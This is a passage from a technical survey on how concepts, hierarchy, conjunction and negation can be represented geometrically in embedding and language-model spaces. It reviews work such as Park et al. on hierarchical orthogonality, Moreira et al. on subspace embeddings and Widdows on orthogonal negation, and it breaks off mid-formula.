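If each concept has its own subspace, an experimenter can change one concept and leave the others alone. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, do this in Stable Diffusion, which starts from noise and turns it into an image in many small steps. At each step the model computes a score, a vector that points towards images more probable under the prompt. They treat this score as the representation of the prompt. To change the style of a portrait, they replace the part of the score that lies in the style subspace:

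s_edited = (I − P) s_original + P s_new

Here P is the projection onto the style subspace and I is the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged. If style occupied only the first coordinate, an original score of (2, 1, 3) and a new one of (5, 4, 0) would combine to give (5, 1, 3). Repeating the same edit has no further effect, whereas adding a style vector twice doubles the shift.

To find a concept's subspace, they write prompts that differ only in that concept and take the differences between the prompts' scores. The prompts "a man" and "a woman" are enough to find the subspace for sex, because a concept with L values needs at most L − 1 dimensions. Artistic style needs more prompts, such as "a mathematician in Art Deco style" and "a mathematician in Impressionist style".

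The edit is exact only if the subspaces are orthogonal. In the colour and shape example, the red square is (3, 2) from the mean. Replacing its part along the colour axis with the blue component (−2, 0) gives (−2, 2), but a blue square should be at (−1, 2). The result has the right amount of "square" but 1.5 times the right amount of "blue", because the projection also removed the part of "square" that lies along the colour axis.

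Wang and colleagues prove that the score factorises if each concept affects its own aspect of the image, independently of the other. Sex and species do not meet this condition. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so no visual feature indicates "male" regardless of species, and the edit failed on this pair. The successful edits show that an experimenter can control one concept at a time. The additivity follows from how the image probabilities factorise, so it is not evidence that the activations inside the network have the same structure.

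### A subordinate concept as its parent plus a refinement

Colours and shapes combine freely, but many other concepts are nested. A mammal is an animal that meets a further condition, so "mammal" is a kind of conjunction. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) claim that the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus an orthogonal vector for the further condition.

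They work with the output vectors that a language model stores for each token. Measuring angles between these vectors requires choosing an inner product, and Park and colleagues choose one that makes freely combinable concepts, such as gender and language, orthogonal. They estimate it by whitening, which replaces the output vector γ(y) of a token y with

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average γ)

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. After whitening, the token vectors vary equally in all directions, and the usual inner product applies.

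In this space, adding the vector ℓ_animal to the final activation should make animal words more probable without making "dog" more probable relative to "cat". This is possible only if all animal words have the same inner product with ℓ_animal. With a suitable origin, all other words have an inner product of zero. Park and colleagues set the length of the vector so that its inner product with every animal word equals its squared length. They then prove that

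ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

Intuitively, a shift towards animals in general must not favour mammals over birds. For example, ℓ_animal could be (2, 0, 0) and ℓ_mammal (2, 1, 0). The vector for "dog" would add another orthogonal component, so more specific concepts have longer vectors.

Park and colleagues ran the test on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated each noun category's vector from some of its words and checked it on the others. These other words scored close to the predicted value, and random words scored close to zero. This did not happen when they shuffled the output vectors among the words. Results for LLaMA-3-8B, a Meta model, were largely similar.

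### Whether the orthogonality is informative

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that whitening and high dimension make almost everything look orthogonal. Two random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.02. The post found the same pattern for categories made of unrelated words and for untrained output vectors. Vectors for "joy" were also nearly orthogonal to "sadness", although the post predicted opposite directions. Park and colleagues' theory predicts orthogonality here too, because a word for joy is not a member of the category "sadness", and in their theory a word that lacks a concept has a zero component for it rather than a negative one.

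Overlapping membership can produce the hierarchical relation by itself. Suppose six tokens have orthogonal vectors of length one, and an arbitrary category contains three of them. The average of those three vectors has a squared length of 1/3 and an inner product of 1/3 with each member. Subtracting the average from any member therefore leaves a vector orthogonal to the average, even though the category has no meaning. The post's example uses the sum of the three vectors, for which this relation fails, but its argument works with the average.

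Park replied that set inclusion does produce orthogonality and described a test that removes this effect by estimating the vectors for a category and its subcategory from different words. In this test, only the unshuffled vectors stayed orthogonal. This is better evidence than the original comparison that the geometry reflects meaning.

Other findings also make it unlikely that whitening creates the whole pattern. Jiang and colleagues report that unrelated concepts tend to be nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2 even with the ordinary inner product, although they warn that the conditions their explanation depends on can fail in practice. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a tool trained to split vectors into many small features produced no meaningful features from output vectors unless they were whitened. Whitening may therefore help reveal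 structure that is already there.

### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Park and colleagues derive this structure from what a concept vector should do when someone adds it to an activation. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a similar geometry from word co-occurrence counts alone. They start by observing that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often in text. The normalised co-occurrence rate falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy.

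Word2vec vectors depend on these rates, so the observation predicts their geometry. Nava and Wyart prove that, in an idealised tree, the strongest direction of variation depends only on a word's level in the hierarchy. The next direction separates the largest branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones separate smaller branches, such as birds and fish. They tested these predictions on trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet. Word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's output vectors both matched the predicted directions much better than vectors with shuffled labels did. The results were similar with and without whitening.

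They also repeated the test of hierarchical orthogonality, measuring the cosine between ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal and ℓ_animal for many such pairs. The cosine was close to zero in Gemma-2B and in artificial vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve. It was not exactly zero in the artificial vectors, even though they contained no noise. Approximate orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchy, because ordinary word statistics would produce it anyway.

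The near-orthogonality applies to vectors estimated from many members of a category, and the vector for the word "animal" itself can behave differently. On the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted for organisms, a word's inner product is 1.97 with itself and 0.57 with the word one step above it in the hierarchy. The difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal" would then have a cosine of about −0.6 with the vector for "animal". "Parent plus orthogonal refinement" therefore describes these word vectors poorly, even where it fits the category vectors well.

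Neither account yet explains how a transformer represents hierarchy while processing text. Nava and Wyart exclude ambiguous words, and their theory does not cover how transformers learn. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method handles only single tokens in the output layer, so it cannot place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". The study examines such names in the intermediate layers. According to Nava and Wyart, it found that a linear map can predict a general concept's activation from the activation of a more specific one. Such a map can rotate and rescale the whole vector, so its success does not imply that the specific concept is the general one plus an orthogonal part.

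## Conjunction as the intersection of subspaces or half-spaces

In set theory, "red and square" is the intersection of the set of red things and the set of square things. This geometric account also treats conjunction as an intersection. It requires each concept to occupy a region of the space, such as a subspace or a half-space, because two different vectors have no overlap.

### The logic of subspaces

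Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann published a logic of subspaces in 1936 as part of their work on quantum mechanics. Widdows, Kitto and Cohen (2021), in *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence*, compare it with Boolean logic, which treats each proposition as a set. The subspace versions of the three operations are:

- "A and B" is the intersection of A and B, as it is for sets.
- "A or B" is the span of A and B, which contains every sum of a vector in A and a vector in B.
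- "Not A" is the orthogonal complement of A.

"Or" cannot be the union of A and B, because the union of two lines is not a subspace. It is instead modeled by their span, which includes points that belong to neither A nor B. Widdows and colleagues illustrate the difference with a journey between two cities. If someone gives the distance as 70 or 80 miles, a true distance of 74 miles fits the description, so the span is a good model of "or". It is a bad model when the departure times are 9am or 11am, because a bus at 10am does not fit.

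This "or" breaks the distributive law of Boolean logic, by which "P and (Q or R)" equals "(P and Q) or (P and R)". The law fails for any three distinct lines through the origin of a plane. For example, let Q be the horizontal axis, R the vertical axis and P the diagonal through (1, 1). The span of Q and R is the whole plane, so "P and (Q or R)" is P. But P meets each of Q and R only at the origin, so "(P and Q) or (P and R)" contains only the origin.

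In this example, R is the orthogonal complement of Q. If P stands for "red" and Q for "tall", then "red and (tall or not tall)" is the same as "red", although "red and tall" and "red and not tall" each contain only the zero vector. The problem disappears if every concept's subspace is spanned by axes from a single perpendicular set. Each concept then corresponds to a set of axes, and the operations follow Boolean logic.

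### Computing an intersection with projections

Projecting onto one subspace and then onto the other gives the orthogonal projection onto their intersection exactly when the two projection matrices, P_A and P_B, commute, meaning that P_A P_B = P_B P_A. Every orthogonal projection matrix is symmetric, so the transpose of P_A P_B is P_B P_A, and the product can be symmetric only if the two are equal. If they are equal, every output lies in both subspaces, and a vector already in both stays the same.

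Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026), in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, give an example in which intersecting subspaces works as conjunction. Three perpendicular axes stand for a man fishing on a boat, a man on a boat who is not fishing, and a man fishing elsewhere. "Man on a boat" is the plane of axes 1 and 2, and "is fishing" is the plane of axes 1 and 3. Projecting (2, 1, 3) onto one plane and then the other, in either order, gives (2, 0, 0), which lies on the axis for a man fishing on a boat.

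Projecting onto one subspace and then another can give a point outside their intersection, as it does for two lines at 45 degrees. Projecting (1, 0) onto the diagonal gives (0.5, 0.5), and projecting that onto the horizontal axis gives (0.5, 0). The lines share only the origin, so the correct result is (0, 0). Repeating the pair of projections gives (0.25, 0), then (0.125, 0), and so on towards zero. For any two subspaces, repeating the projections approaches the projection onto the intersection, but a single round can be far from it.

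### Why an exact intersection is usually empty

In a space of d dimensions, subspaces with a and b dimensions must share at least a + b − d dimensions. If they have no special relation to each other, they share exactly that many, or none if the number is negative. Two different planes in three dimensions therefore meet in a line. Two generic 10-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional activation space meet only at the origin. Two subspaces of that space must share a line only if their dimensions add up to at least 4,097.

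Allowing some tolerance does not help with random subspaces. Svozil notes that the inner product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/√d, which is 1/64 for d = 4096. Projecting a vector from one random 10-dimensional subspace onto another keeps about 0.24% of its squared length on average.

The subspaces for related concepts may well share directions. But researchers estimate these subspaces from a limited number of examples, and a small error turns one shared direction into two directions at a slight angle. The exact intersection then contains only the zero vector. A practical method has to keep directions that lie nearly in both subspaces. Conceptors, matrices that weaken a direction more when a concept's examples use it less, provide one such soft intersection.

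Intersection also conflicts with the additive picture, in which "red" and "square" each have their own direction. The lines along these directions meet only at the origin, but the vector for a red square lies in the plane they span, which represents "red or square" in subspace logic. Part of the difficulty is that orthogonality has different meanings in the two fields. Svozil points out that orthogonal directions can represent mutually exclusive outcomes in a quantum measurement, but only prevent interference between features in a language model.

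The two pictures are compatible if "red" is a much larger subspace that contains the "red" direction and the directions for all shapes. If "square" similarly contains the directions for all colours, the intersection includes the plane of "red" and "square". Broad concepts then need many more dimensions than specific ones. But the "red" subspace would also contain vectors with a shape component and no red component, because a subspace includes every weighted sum of its directions, including sums in which "red" has a weight of zero.

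### Training representations that intersect

Moreira and colleagues showed that a network can learn subspaces for which these operations are useful. The number of dimensions of a subspace is a whole number, so ordinary training cannot adjust it gradually. They therefore replace the projection with a soft version. For a matrix X whose columns span the subspace, it is

P = X (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀ

Here Xᵀ is the transpose of X, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. If X has singular value σ along a direction, the soft projection keeps the fraction σ² / (σ² + λ) of a vector's component in that direction. With λ = 0.2, it keeps 83% of the component when σ = 1 and 5% when σ = 0.1. The sum of these fractions over all singular directions is the effective number of dimensions.

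They measure how far A lies inside B with the score

inclusion of A in B = Tr(P_A P_B) / Tr(P_A)

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With exact projections, the score is 1 if A lies entirely within B and 0 if the two are orthogonal. Unlike cosine similarity, the score depends on the order of A and B, so it can represent that every dog is an animal without implying that every animal is a dog.

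The sentence experiments used SNLI for training, a collection of about 550,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair is labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Training moves the first sentence's subspace into the subspaces of sentences it entails and away from those of sentences it contradicts. This helps explain how conjunction can work without training examples of conjunction. If a sentence's subspace lies inside the subspaces of two others, it also lies inside their intersection. If it is orthogonal to a third subspace, it lies inside that subspace's orthogonal complement.

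To test this, Moreira and colleagues combined the subspaces of separate sentences. One scene, in which two children eat sandwiches on a red picnic blanket, entails "People are eating" and "People sitting on a blanket" and contradicts "People sitting directly on the grass". From 150 such scenes they built 600 tests, half with "and" and half with "and not". The table gives the AUC, which is the percentage chance that a combination the scene entails scores higher than one it contradicts. Guessing would give 50.

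| Representation | "A and B" | "A and not B" |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors, combined by averaging or subtraction | 83–91 | 49–69 |
| Boxes, combined by intersection | 90–92 | not tested |
| Subspaces | 95–97 | 90–96 |

A box is a region with sides parallel to the axes. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, but the region outside a box is not, so boxes have no simple negation operation.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vector method, because its classifier was trained on vectors of actual sentences but tested on averages and differences of such vectors, which it had never seen. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the sentences. Moreira and colleagues also removed examples in which a baseline misjudged one of the single sentences. This separates errors in combining sentences from errors in reading them, but the remaining examples are easier.

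The method also approximates the intersection by a single product of soft projections. The paper bounds the error from softening the projections, but not the error that arises when they do not commute. The high scores therefore show that the product ranks combinations well, but they do not establish how close it is to the true intersection.

On WordNet, subspaces in 128 dimensions reproduced the known links between nouns with a mean average precision of 98.6%, against 95.1% for vectors with 128 entries. But each subspace came from a 128-by-128 matrix, so it had 128 times as many adjustable numbers. In a harder task, the methods had to predict missing links after training on data that included 10% of the indirect links, such as the link from "dog" to "animal" that follows from intermediate steps. Subspaces had an F1 score, which balances missed links against false ones, of 94.3, against 89.4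 for the best alternative. With 50% of the indirect links, the best alternative scored higher, with 97.0 against 95.5. On ordinary SNLI classification, subspaces and the best vector method had nearly equal accuracy (85.8% and 85.7%).

More general concepts also had more dimensions. The effective number of dimensions rose from "A red car drives down the street" to "A vehicle is on the road" to "A vehicle", as one would expect if specific concepts have to fit inside general ones.

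These experiments show that such a representation is feasible, but not that ordinary language models have one. Moreira and colleagues added a new output module to two sentence encoders and retrained each encoder and its module with a loss that rewarded inclusion. Next-word prediction has no such reward. The encoders also processed the sentences separately, so the test did not compare the intersection with the subspace for a sentence containing "and".

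### Concepts as overlapping half-spaces

Unlike a subspace, a half-space can exclude points with too little of an attribute. In Xiong's Lattice Representation Hypothesis, a concept is the intersection of its attributes' half-spaces, so the conjunction of two concepts has to satisfy the attributes of both.

Half-spaces also avoid the empty-intersection problem. Each has a normal, the direction along which one measures the attribute. Suppose that no normal is a weighted sum of the others, which is possible as long as there are no more attributes than dimensions. Then, for any choice of readings along the normals, some point has those readings. If every chosen reading is above its threshold, that point lies inside every half-space.

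For example, let the normals be u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v = (0, 1, 0), with thresholds of 1 and 2. The point (−0.67, 3, 0) has dot products of about 2 with u and 3 with v, so it lies in both half-spaces even though the normals are far from orthogonal. Xiong applies the same algebra to points that lie on every boundary. Moving the origin to such a point makes all the thresholds zero.

The guarantee is too broad, because it also covers concepts that exclude each other. If "alive" and "dead" have independent normals, some points count as both. Their half-spaces can be disjoint only if the normals are dependent, as when they point in opposite directions. Even if the half-spaces overlap, a language model may never produce an activation there.

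### From attributes to a lattice

The "lattice" in Xiong's hypothesis comes from Formal Concept Analysis, a mathematical theory that starts with a table of objects and their attributes. A formal concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, provided that no other object has all of those attributes. These concepts form a lattice, which means that any two have a meet, the most general concept that falls under both, and a join, the most specific concept that covers both. If birds are the animals that fly and predators are the animals that hunt, the meet of "bird" and "predator" is "bird of prey".

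Xiong proves that attribute directions with thresholds produce a lattice. The proof uses the vectors only to fill in a table of which objects have which attributes. Every such table produces a lattice, so the theorem would hold for random vectors too. Evidence about language models therefore has to come from checking whether their vectors give the right table and the right relations between concepts.

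Xiong took 1,009 to 7,704 concepts from each of five WordNet domains. GPT-4o proposed 60 to 184 attributes per domain and labelled every concept for each attribute. Xiong then ran the concepts' names through LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B and averaged the final-layer vectors over tokens and synonyms. For each attribute, Xiong used linear discriminant analysis to find the direction that best separated concepts with the attribute from those without it, and set the threshold halfway between the two groups' average readings.

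A second test measured whether the attributes also reveal which concept falls under which. Each concept has a profile π, which lists its average reading on every attribute and which Xiong scales to length one. The score for A falling under B is

inclusion of A in B = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

The sums run over the attributes m. The function φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1 as the attribute becomes stronger in A. For an invented example with the attributes "flies" and "hunts", let "bird" be (1, 0) and "bird of prey" be (0.71, 0.71). The inclusion of "bird of prey" in "bird" is 0.67, which is correctly higher than the 0.62 for "bird" in "bird of prey". The score is not a probability of membership, because a profile of length one has no entry above 1, so no inclusion score can exceed 0.73, even for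 a concept compared with itself.

The table shows the F1 scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The "mean" baseline uses category averages instead of the discriminant directions.

| Domain | Attributes: half-spaces | Attributes: mean | Attributes: random | Inclusion: half-spaces | Inclusion: mean | Inclusion: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 45.3 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 47.3 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 63.3 | 47.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
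| Food | 80.1 | 68.1 | 46.4 | 75.4 | 55.7 | 33.3 |
| Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 48.6 | 68.3 | 59.1 | 50.2 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 68.4 | 50.1 | 69.6 | 56.8 | 49.8 |

Gemma-7B gave similar results for the half-spaces. Mistral-7B was close on attributes but weaker on inclusion, and for plants its half-spaces did worse than the mean baseline (57.1 against 60.5). Larger LLaMA models improved mainly on the abstract domains, events and cognition. The attribute scores are good evidence that a linear boundary can separate many attributes, although the labels came from another language model. The scores don't show that the models use these boundaries, because Xiong did not change any activations.

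### Does the meet behave like "and"?

Xiong also tested the meet directly, using the method to rank candidates for the meet and join of 200 concept pairs per domain and taking the correct answers from WordNet. The method ranked these answers higher than random scoring or averaging the two concepts' vectors did, with the largest gains for animals, plants and food.

The published examples are less convincing. The top candidates for "dog and wolf" are "dog", "hound", "puppy" and "terrier", and those for "horse and zebra" are "horse", "pony", "stallion" and "mare". None of these is both a dog and a wolf, or both a horse and a zebra. They look more like words related to the first concept. The candidates for joins are better, and those for "dog or wolf" include "predator", "animal" and "canine".

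The scoring formula for the meet also conflicts with the meet's definition, which requires it to satisfy the attributes of both concepts. A bird of prey, for example, must both fly and hunt. But the formula gives the meet the lower of the two concepts' readings on each attribute. If "bird" is (1, 0) on "flies" and "hunts" and "predator" is (0, 1), the lower readings are (0, 0), which requires neither attribute. The higher readings would give (1, 1), as required, but the paper uses those for the join. This mismatch makes the rankings hard to interpret as evidence for intersection.

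### Human judgements of "and"

Even a perfect intersection might be the wrong model of conjunction in everyday language. Nothing can belong to the intersection of A and B more than it belongs to A or to B, and this limit also holds for soft regions that use the lower of the two degrees of membership or their product. People often judge that something belongs to a conjunction more strongly than this limit allows.

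Aerts, Sozzo and Veloz (2015), in *Quantum Structure of Negation and Conjunction in Human Thought*, review the evidence. The best-known example is the guppy, which people consider a very typical pet fish but neither a very typical pet nor a very typical fish. This does not by itself contradict set intersection, because it concerns typicality, and a thing can be typical of a narrow category without being typical of a broader one. The psychologist James Hampton found stronger evidence in judgments of membership. People often judge something to be a member of "A and B" more readily than a member of A or of B, a result known as overextension.

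Aerts et al. asked 40 colleagues and friends to judge 24 items for each of four pairs of concepts: home furnishings and furniture, spices and herbs, pets and farmyard animals, and fruits and vegetables. Participants judged each item against the single concepts, their negations, and the combinations "A and B", "A and not B", "not A and B" and "not A and not B". They used a seven-point scale, but the analysis considered only whether they counted the item as a member. "Goldfish" was overextended on all four combinations for pets and farmyard animals, as was "mustard" for fruits and vegetables.

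The wording may have contributed, because "fruits and vegetables" can also mean everything that is either a fruit or a vegetable. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Hampton found overextension with phrases such as "games which are also sports", which rule out that reading, and with "games which are not sports".

To explain the results, Aerts and colleagues use a quantum model with two parts. One part follows classical probability. In the other, a combined concept is a superposition, which is a vector proportional to the sum of the vectors for A and B. If a and b are the membership weights of an item in A and B, the second part gives

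(a + b) / 2 + interference

The interference term can be positive or negative and depends on how the two vectors relate to the item. The average of a and b is higher than the smaller of them, so this part allows overextension even without interference. With enough positive interference, the result exceeds both weights. The full model is a weighted mixture of the two parts.

In classical probability, the weights of the four combinations must add up to 1, because every item falls under exactly one of them. Aerts and colleagues found a strong violation of this rule, and it is the most regular result in the data. The violation was almost the same for all four pairs of concepts and close to the average prediction of their model. They take this as support for quantum structure in human thought.

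Plain averaging would also produce a constant violation. If the weight of each combination is the average of its two parts' weights, and the weights of a concept and its negation add up to 1, the weights of the four combinations add up to 2 for every item. The regularity therefore supports some form of averaging but doesn't require quantum mathematics. The interference term can also differ from item to item, which gives the quantum model considerable freedom to fit the data.

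The quantum model is also a poor guide to the mechanism inside a language model. Svozil points out that ordinary transformers lack the complex amplitudes and the probability rule that quantum interference requires. The human results matter for choosing what a conjunction operation should reproduce, since language models learn from text that people write. An item that satisfies the database query "A and B" must satisfy A. But a model that applied this limit to degrees of membership, so that nothing could belong more to "pet fish" than to "fish", could fit the way people use the phrase worse than a model that averages membership in "pet" and "fish".

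## Candidate maps for negation and the laws they obey

In the logic of subspaces, "not A" is the orthogonal complement of A. Taking the complement is one of several candidate maps for negation, and the choice among them depends partly on what "not" means.

### Three meanings of "not A"

In logic, "not red" applies to everything that is not red, including lemons and prime numbers. In conversation, it usually has a narrower meaning. Someone who says a shirt is not red implies that it has some other colour, and someone who says a film was not good often means that it was bad. "Not A" can therefore mean the complement of A, a plausible alternative of the same kind, or the opposite of A.

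In *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*, Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017) compare "This is not a dog, it is a wolf" with "This is not a dog, it is a screwdriver". Wolves and screwdrivers both belong to the logical complement of "dog", but only the wolf sounds natural. Context can change which alternatives sound natural. "This is not a boy" does not normally suggest a submarine, but it could in a vision test that uses pictures of boys and submarines.

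An alternative to a word can also differ from its opposite. Rodatz, Shaikh and Yeh (2021) point out in *Conversational Negation using Worldly Context in Compositional Distributional Semantics* that "cheerful" appears in similar contexts to "happy", but "Alice is not happy" suggests that she is sad.

Word statistics help little with any of these meanings. "A dog was barking" and "No dog was barking" surround the noun with almost the same words, so vectors learned from neighbouring words are almost the same for a predicate and its negation. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also get similar vectors for this reason.

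### Five maps on one vector

Let h = (3, 1, 2) be an activation and u = (1, 0, 0) the direction for "red", so that h contains 3 units of "red". Let I be the identity matrix and X = uuᵀ the matrix that projects onto the line spanned by u. The table shows the result of applying each map to h, with s = (−4, 0, 0) as the constant shift.

| Map | Formula | Result | Applied twice | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
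| Sign reversal | −h | (−3, −1, −2) | (3, 1, 2) | no information, but it reverses unrelated content |
| Projection onto the complement | h − (h · u) u | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | the amount of "red" |
| Reflection | h − 2(h · u) u | (−3, 1, 2) | (3, 1, 2) | nothing |
| Constant shift | h + s | (−1, 1, 2) | (−5, 1, 2) | nothing |
| Operator complement | I − X | a matrix that sends h to (0, 1, 2) | X | nothing from X, but the amount of "red" from h |

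Sign reversal suits a vector that represents a single concept, but an activation usually represents much more. If the second coordinate of h encoded the language of the text, sign reversal would change that coordinate too.

Projection sends (3, 1, 2) and (−7, 1, 2) to the same point, so no later step can recover the difference. Negating twice has the same effect as negating once. The result is also ambiguous, because zero could mean that the object is not red or that the text doesn't mention its colour.

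Reflection satisfies the law of double negation, but it produces an opposite of equal strength instead of a complement. The result also depends on the neutral point: the reflection of 3 is −3 if the neutral point is 0, but −1 if it is 1. A vector at the neutral point does not change. The recipe for "not" in word vectors is a reflection through the centre of a category.

Projection and reflection both have the form h − a(h · u)u, with a = 1 for projection and a = 2 for reflection. A map of this form multiplies the "red" coordinate by 1 − a, so applying it twice multiplies the coordinate by (1 − a)², which equals 1 only if a is 0 or 2. Since a = 0 leaves h unchanged, reflection is the only map of this form that changes h and restores it when applied again.

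A non-zero constant shift cannot satisfy double negation, because if G(x) = x + s, then G(G(x)) = x + 2s, which equals x only if s = 0. The law fails even if only direction matters, because x + 2s points in the same direction as x only if s is a multiple of x, and a single non-zero s cannot be a multiple of vectors that point in different directions. Subtracting s undoes the shift, but subtraction is a different map. A constant shift also adds the same vector to every concept, so a shift that turns "red" into "not red" would lower the amount of "red" in "not tall" too. It is better suited to recording that a statement contains "not" than to changing what the statement describes.

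The operator complement negates a concept by replacing its matrix X with I − X. Doing this twice gives I − (I − X) = X, so the double negation law holds. Applying the matrix I − X to the activation h gives (0, 1, 2), and applying it again leaves (0, 1, 2) unchanged instead of restoring h. Negating a concept and removing it from an activation therefore obey different laws, although both use the same matrix.

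Some theories avoid the problem by representing sentences in a two-dimensional space, with (1, 0) for "true" and (0, 1) for "false". Negation then swaps the two coordinates, which is a reflection across the diagonal. Kruszewski and colleagues object that the swap makes sense only where coordinates stand for truth values, and the coordinates of learned word vectors don't stand for truth values.

### Removing a meaning from a search query

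Projection has had its clearest practical use in document search. Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, defined an operation on two words:

a NOT b = a − [(a · b) / (b · b)] b

The result is orthogonal to b. The operation represents "a but not b", and it gives no vector for "not b" alone.

The standard example is "suit NOT lawsuit". The vector for "suit" mixes a legal meaning and a clothing meaning, and someone shopping for clothes wants only the second. To illustrate with invented numbers, let "lawsuit" be (1, 0), "garment" (0.6, 0.8) and "suit" their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Projecting out "lawsuit" leaves (0, 0.8). The cosine similarity to "lawsuit" falls from 0.89 to 0, as intended, but the similarity to "garment" also falls, from 0.89 to 0.80, because the projection removes whatever the two meanings share.

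A Boolean search excludes documents that contain the word "lawsuit". The projection also lowers the rank of documents about plaintiffs and litigation, because their vectors lie near that of "lawsuit". Dominic Widdows and colleagues report that in his experiments with Stanley Peters, synonyms and neighbours of the excluded word appeared up to 76% less often than with Boolean methods. A search could achieve this reduction while also losing relevant documents.

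Basile, Caputo and Semeraro later measured the quality of the whole ranking. They averaged the vectors of five relevant documents and made the average orthogonal to the vector of one irrelevant document. Mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents come earlier, rose by up to 10.8% over a standard baseline. With 40 relevant and 40 irrelevant documents, it rose by 66%. Some of the larger gain probably came from knowing more relevant documents, not from the negation.

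Kruszewski and colleagues accept that orthogonality suits search but consider it too strict for language in general. An Italian who is not Roman still shares many properties with Romans, such as speaking Italian, and the projection would remove those properties too.

### Negating the matrix instead of the vector

In the search method, a word is a vector but its negation is a whole subspace. Lewis (2020), in *Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, avoids this mismatch by representing both as matrices. The matrix for a word is a weighted sum over vectors wᵢ for its instances:

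X = p₁w₁w₁ᵀ + p₂w₂w₂ᵀ + …

The instances of "mammal" include dogs, cats and whales. Lewis took them from WordNet, used their GloVe vectors and weighted them equally. In quantum theory, such a matrix is a density matrix if its diagonal entries add up to 1.

The matrix X assigns a weight, or eigenvalue, to each of a set of perpendicular directions. Negation replaces X with I − X, which keeps the directions and changes each weight λ to 1 − λ. A weight above 1 would become negative, which the theory does not allow, so Lewis rescales each matrix to make its largest weight 1.

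This negation handles entailment correctly. A entails B if B − A has no negative eigenvalues, which means that B gives at least as much weight as A in every direction. Since

(I − A) − (I − B) = B − A,

A entails B exactly when "not B" entails "not A". For example, suppose that three axes stand for dogs, cats and stones. "Dog" has the weights (1, 0, 0) and "animal" has (1, 1, 0). "Not dog" then has (0, 1, 1) and "not animal" has (0, 0, 1), so "not animal" lies within "not dog".

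A reflection cannot reverse entailment in this way. Let A be the matrix for "dog" and B the matrix for "animal". Applying a reflection R to the vectors behind A turns it into RAR, and B likewise becomes RBR. The difference RBR − RAR equals R(B − A)R, which has the same eigenvalues as B − A, so "not dog" would still entail "not animal". Rodatz and colleagues cite a more general proof that unitary maps, which include all rotations and reflections, never reverse this order.

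The operator complement still breaks one law of logic, the law of noncontradiction, which requires "A and not A" to have zero weight in every direction. If a direction has a weight of 0.5 in A, it also has a weight of 0.5 in "not A". If "and" multiplies the weights, "A and not A" then has a weight of 0.25 in that direction. The law holds only if every weight is 0 or 1, as in an exact projection.

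Lewis tested the method on short sentences such as "dogs run", which entails "mammals move" if the two mean "some dogs run" and "some mammals move". With the nouns negated, "some non-mammals run" should entail "some non-dogs move". The table shows AUC scores for 300-dimensional word vectors on one of Lewis's two measures of entailment. The combined method multiplies the noun and verb matrices entry by entry.

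| Method | No negation | Noun negated | Verb negated | Both negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun only | 92.6 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 92.3 |
| Average of noun and verb | 94.7 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| Noun and verb multiplied | 96.0 | 87.4 | 93.1 | 95.0 |

The noun-only scores barely change under negation because the measure depends only on the eigenvalues of B − A, and negating and swapping the two nouns leaves this difference the same. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether I − X matches the use of "not" in language. Lewis does not explain why multiplication did worse than ignoring the verb when only the noun was negated. Every non-entailing pair was an entailing pair in reverse order, and Lewis expects that adding random pairs would lower the scores.

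### Reversing only the part that "not" changes

The complement of "red" includes every other colour, but also everything that has no colour. Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, propose a map that keeps "not red" among the colours. They divide a word's vector into a domain part and a value part. "Red" and "blue" would share the domain of colour but have different values. Negation leaves the domain part unchanged and multiplies some of the value coordinates by −μ, where μ is between 0 and 1.

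If the first coordinate of h is the value and the other two are the domain, μ = 0.5 turns (3, 1, 2) into (−1.5, 1, 2). A second negation gives (0.75, 1, 2). The map deliberately breaks the law of double negation, because Hermann and colleagues argue that "good" is more positive than "not bad" and that "not not good" is close to neutral. Each further "not" moves the value closer to zero, so the map predicts that a long chain of negations means very little.

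They then show that a common type of model cannot learn this operation. In such a model, each word has a vector v for its content and a matrix M for its effect on other words. In a simplified version without non-linear steps, the phrase "not a" has the vector

M_not v_a + M_a v_not

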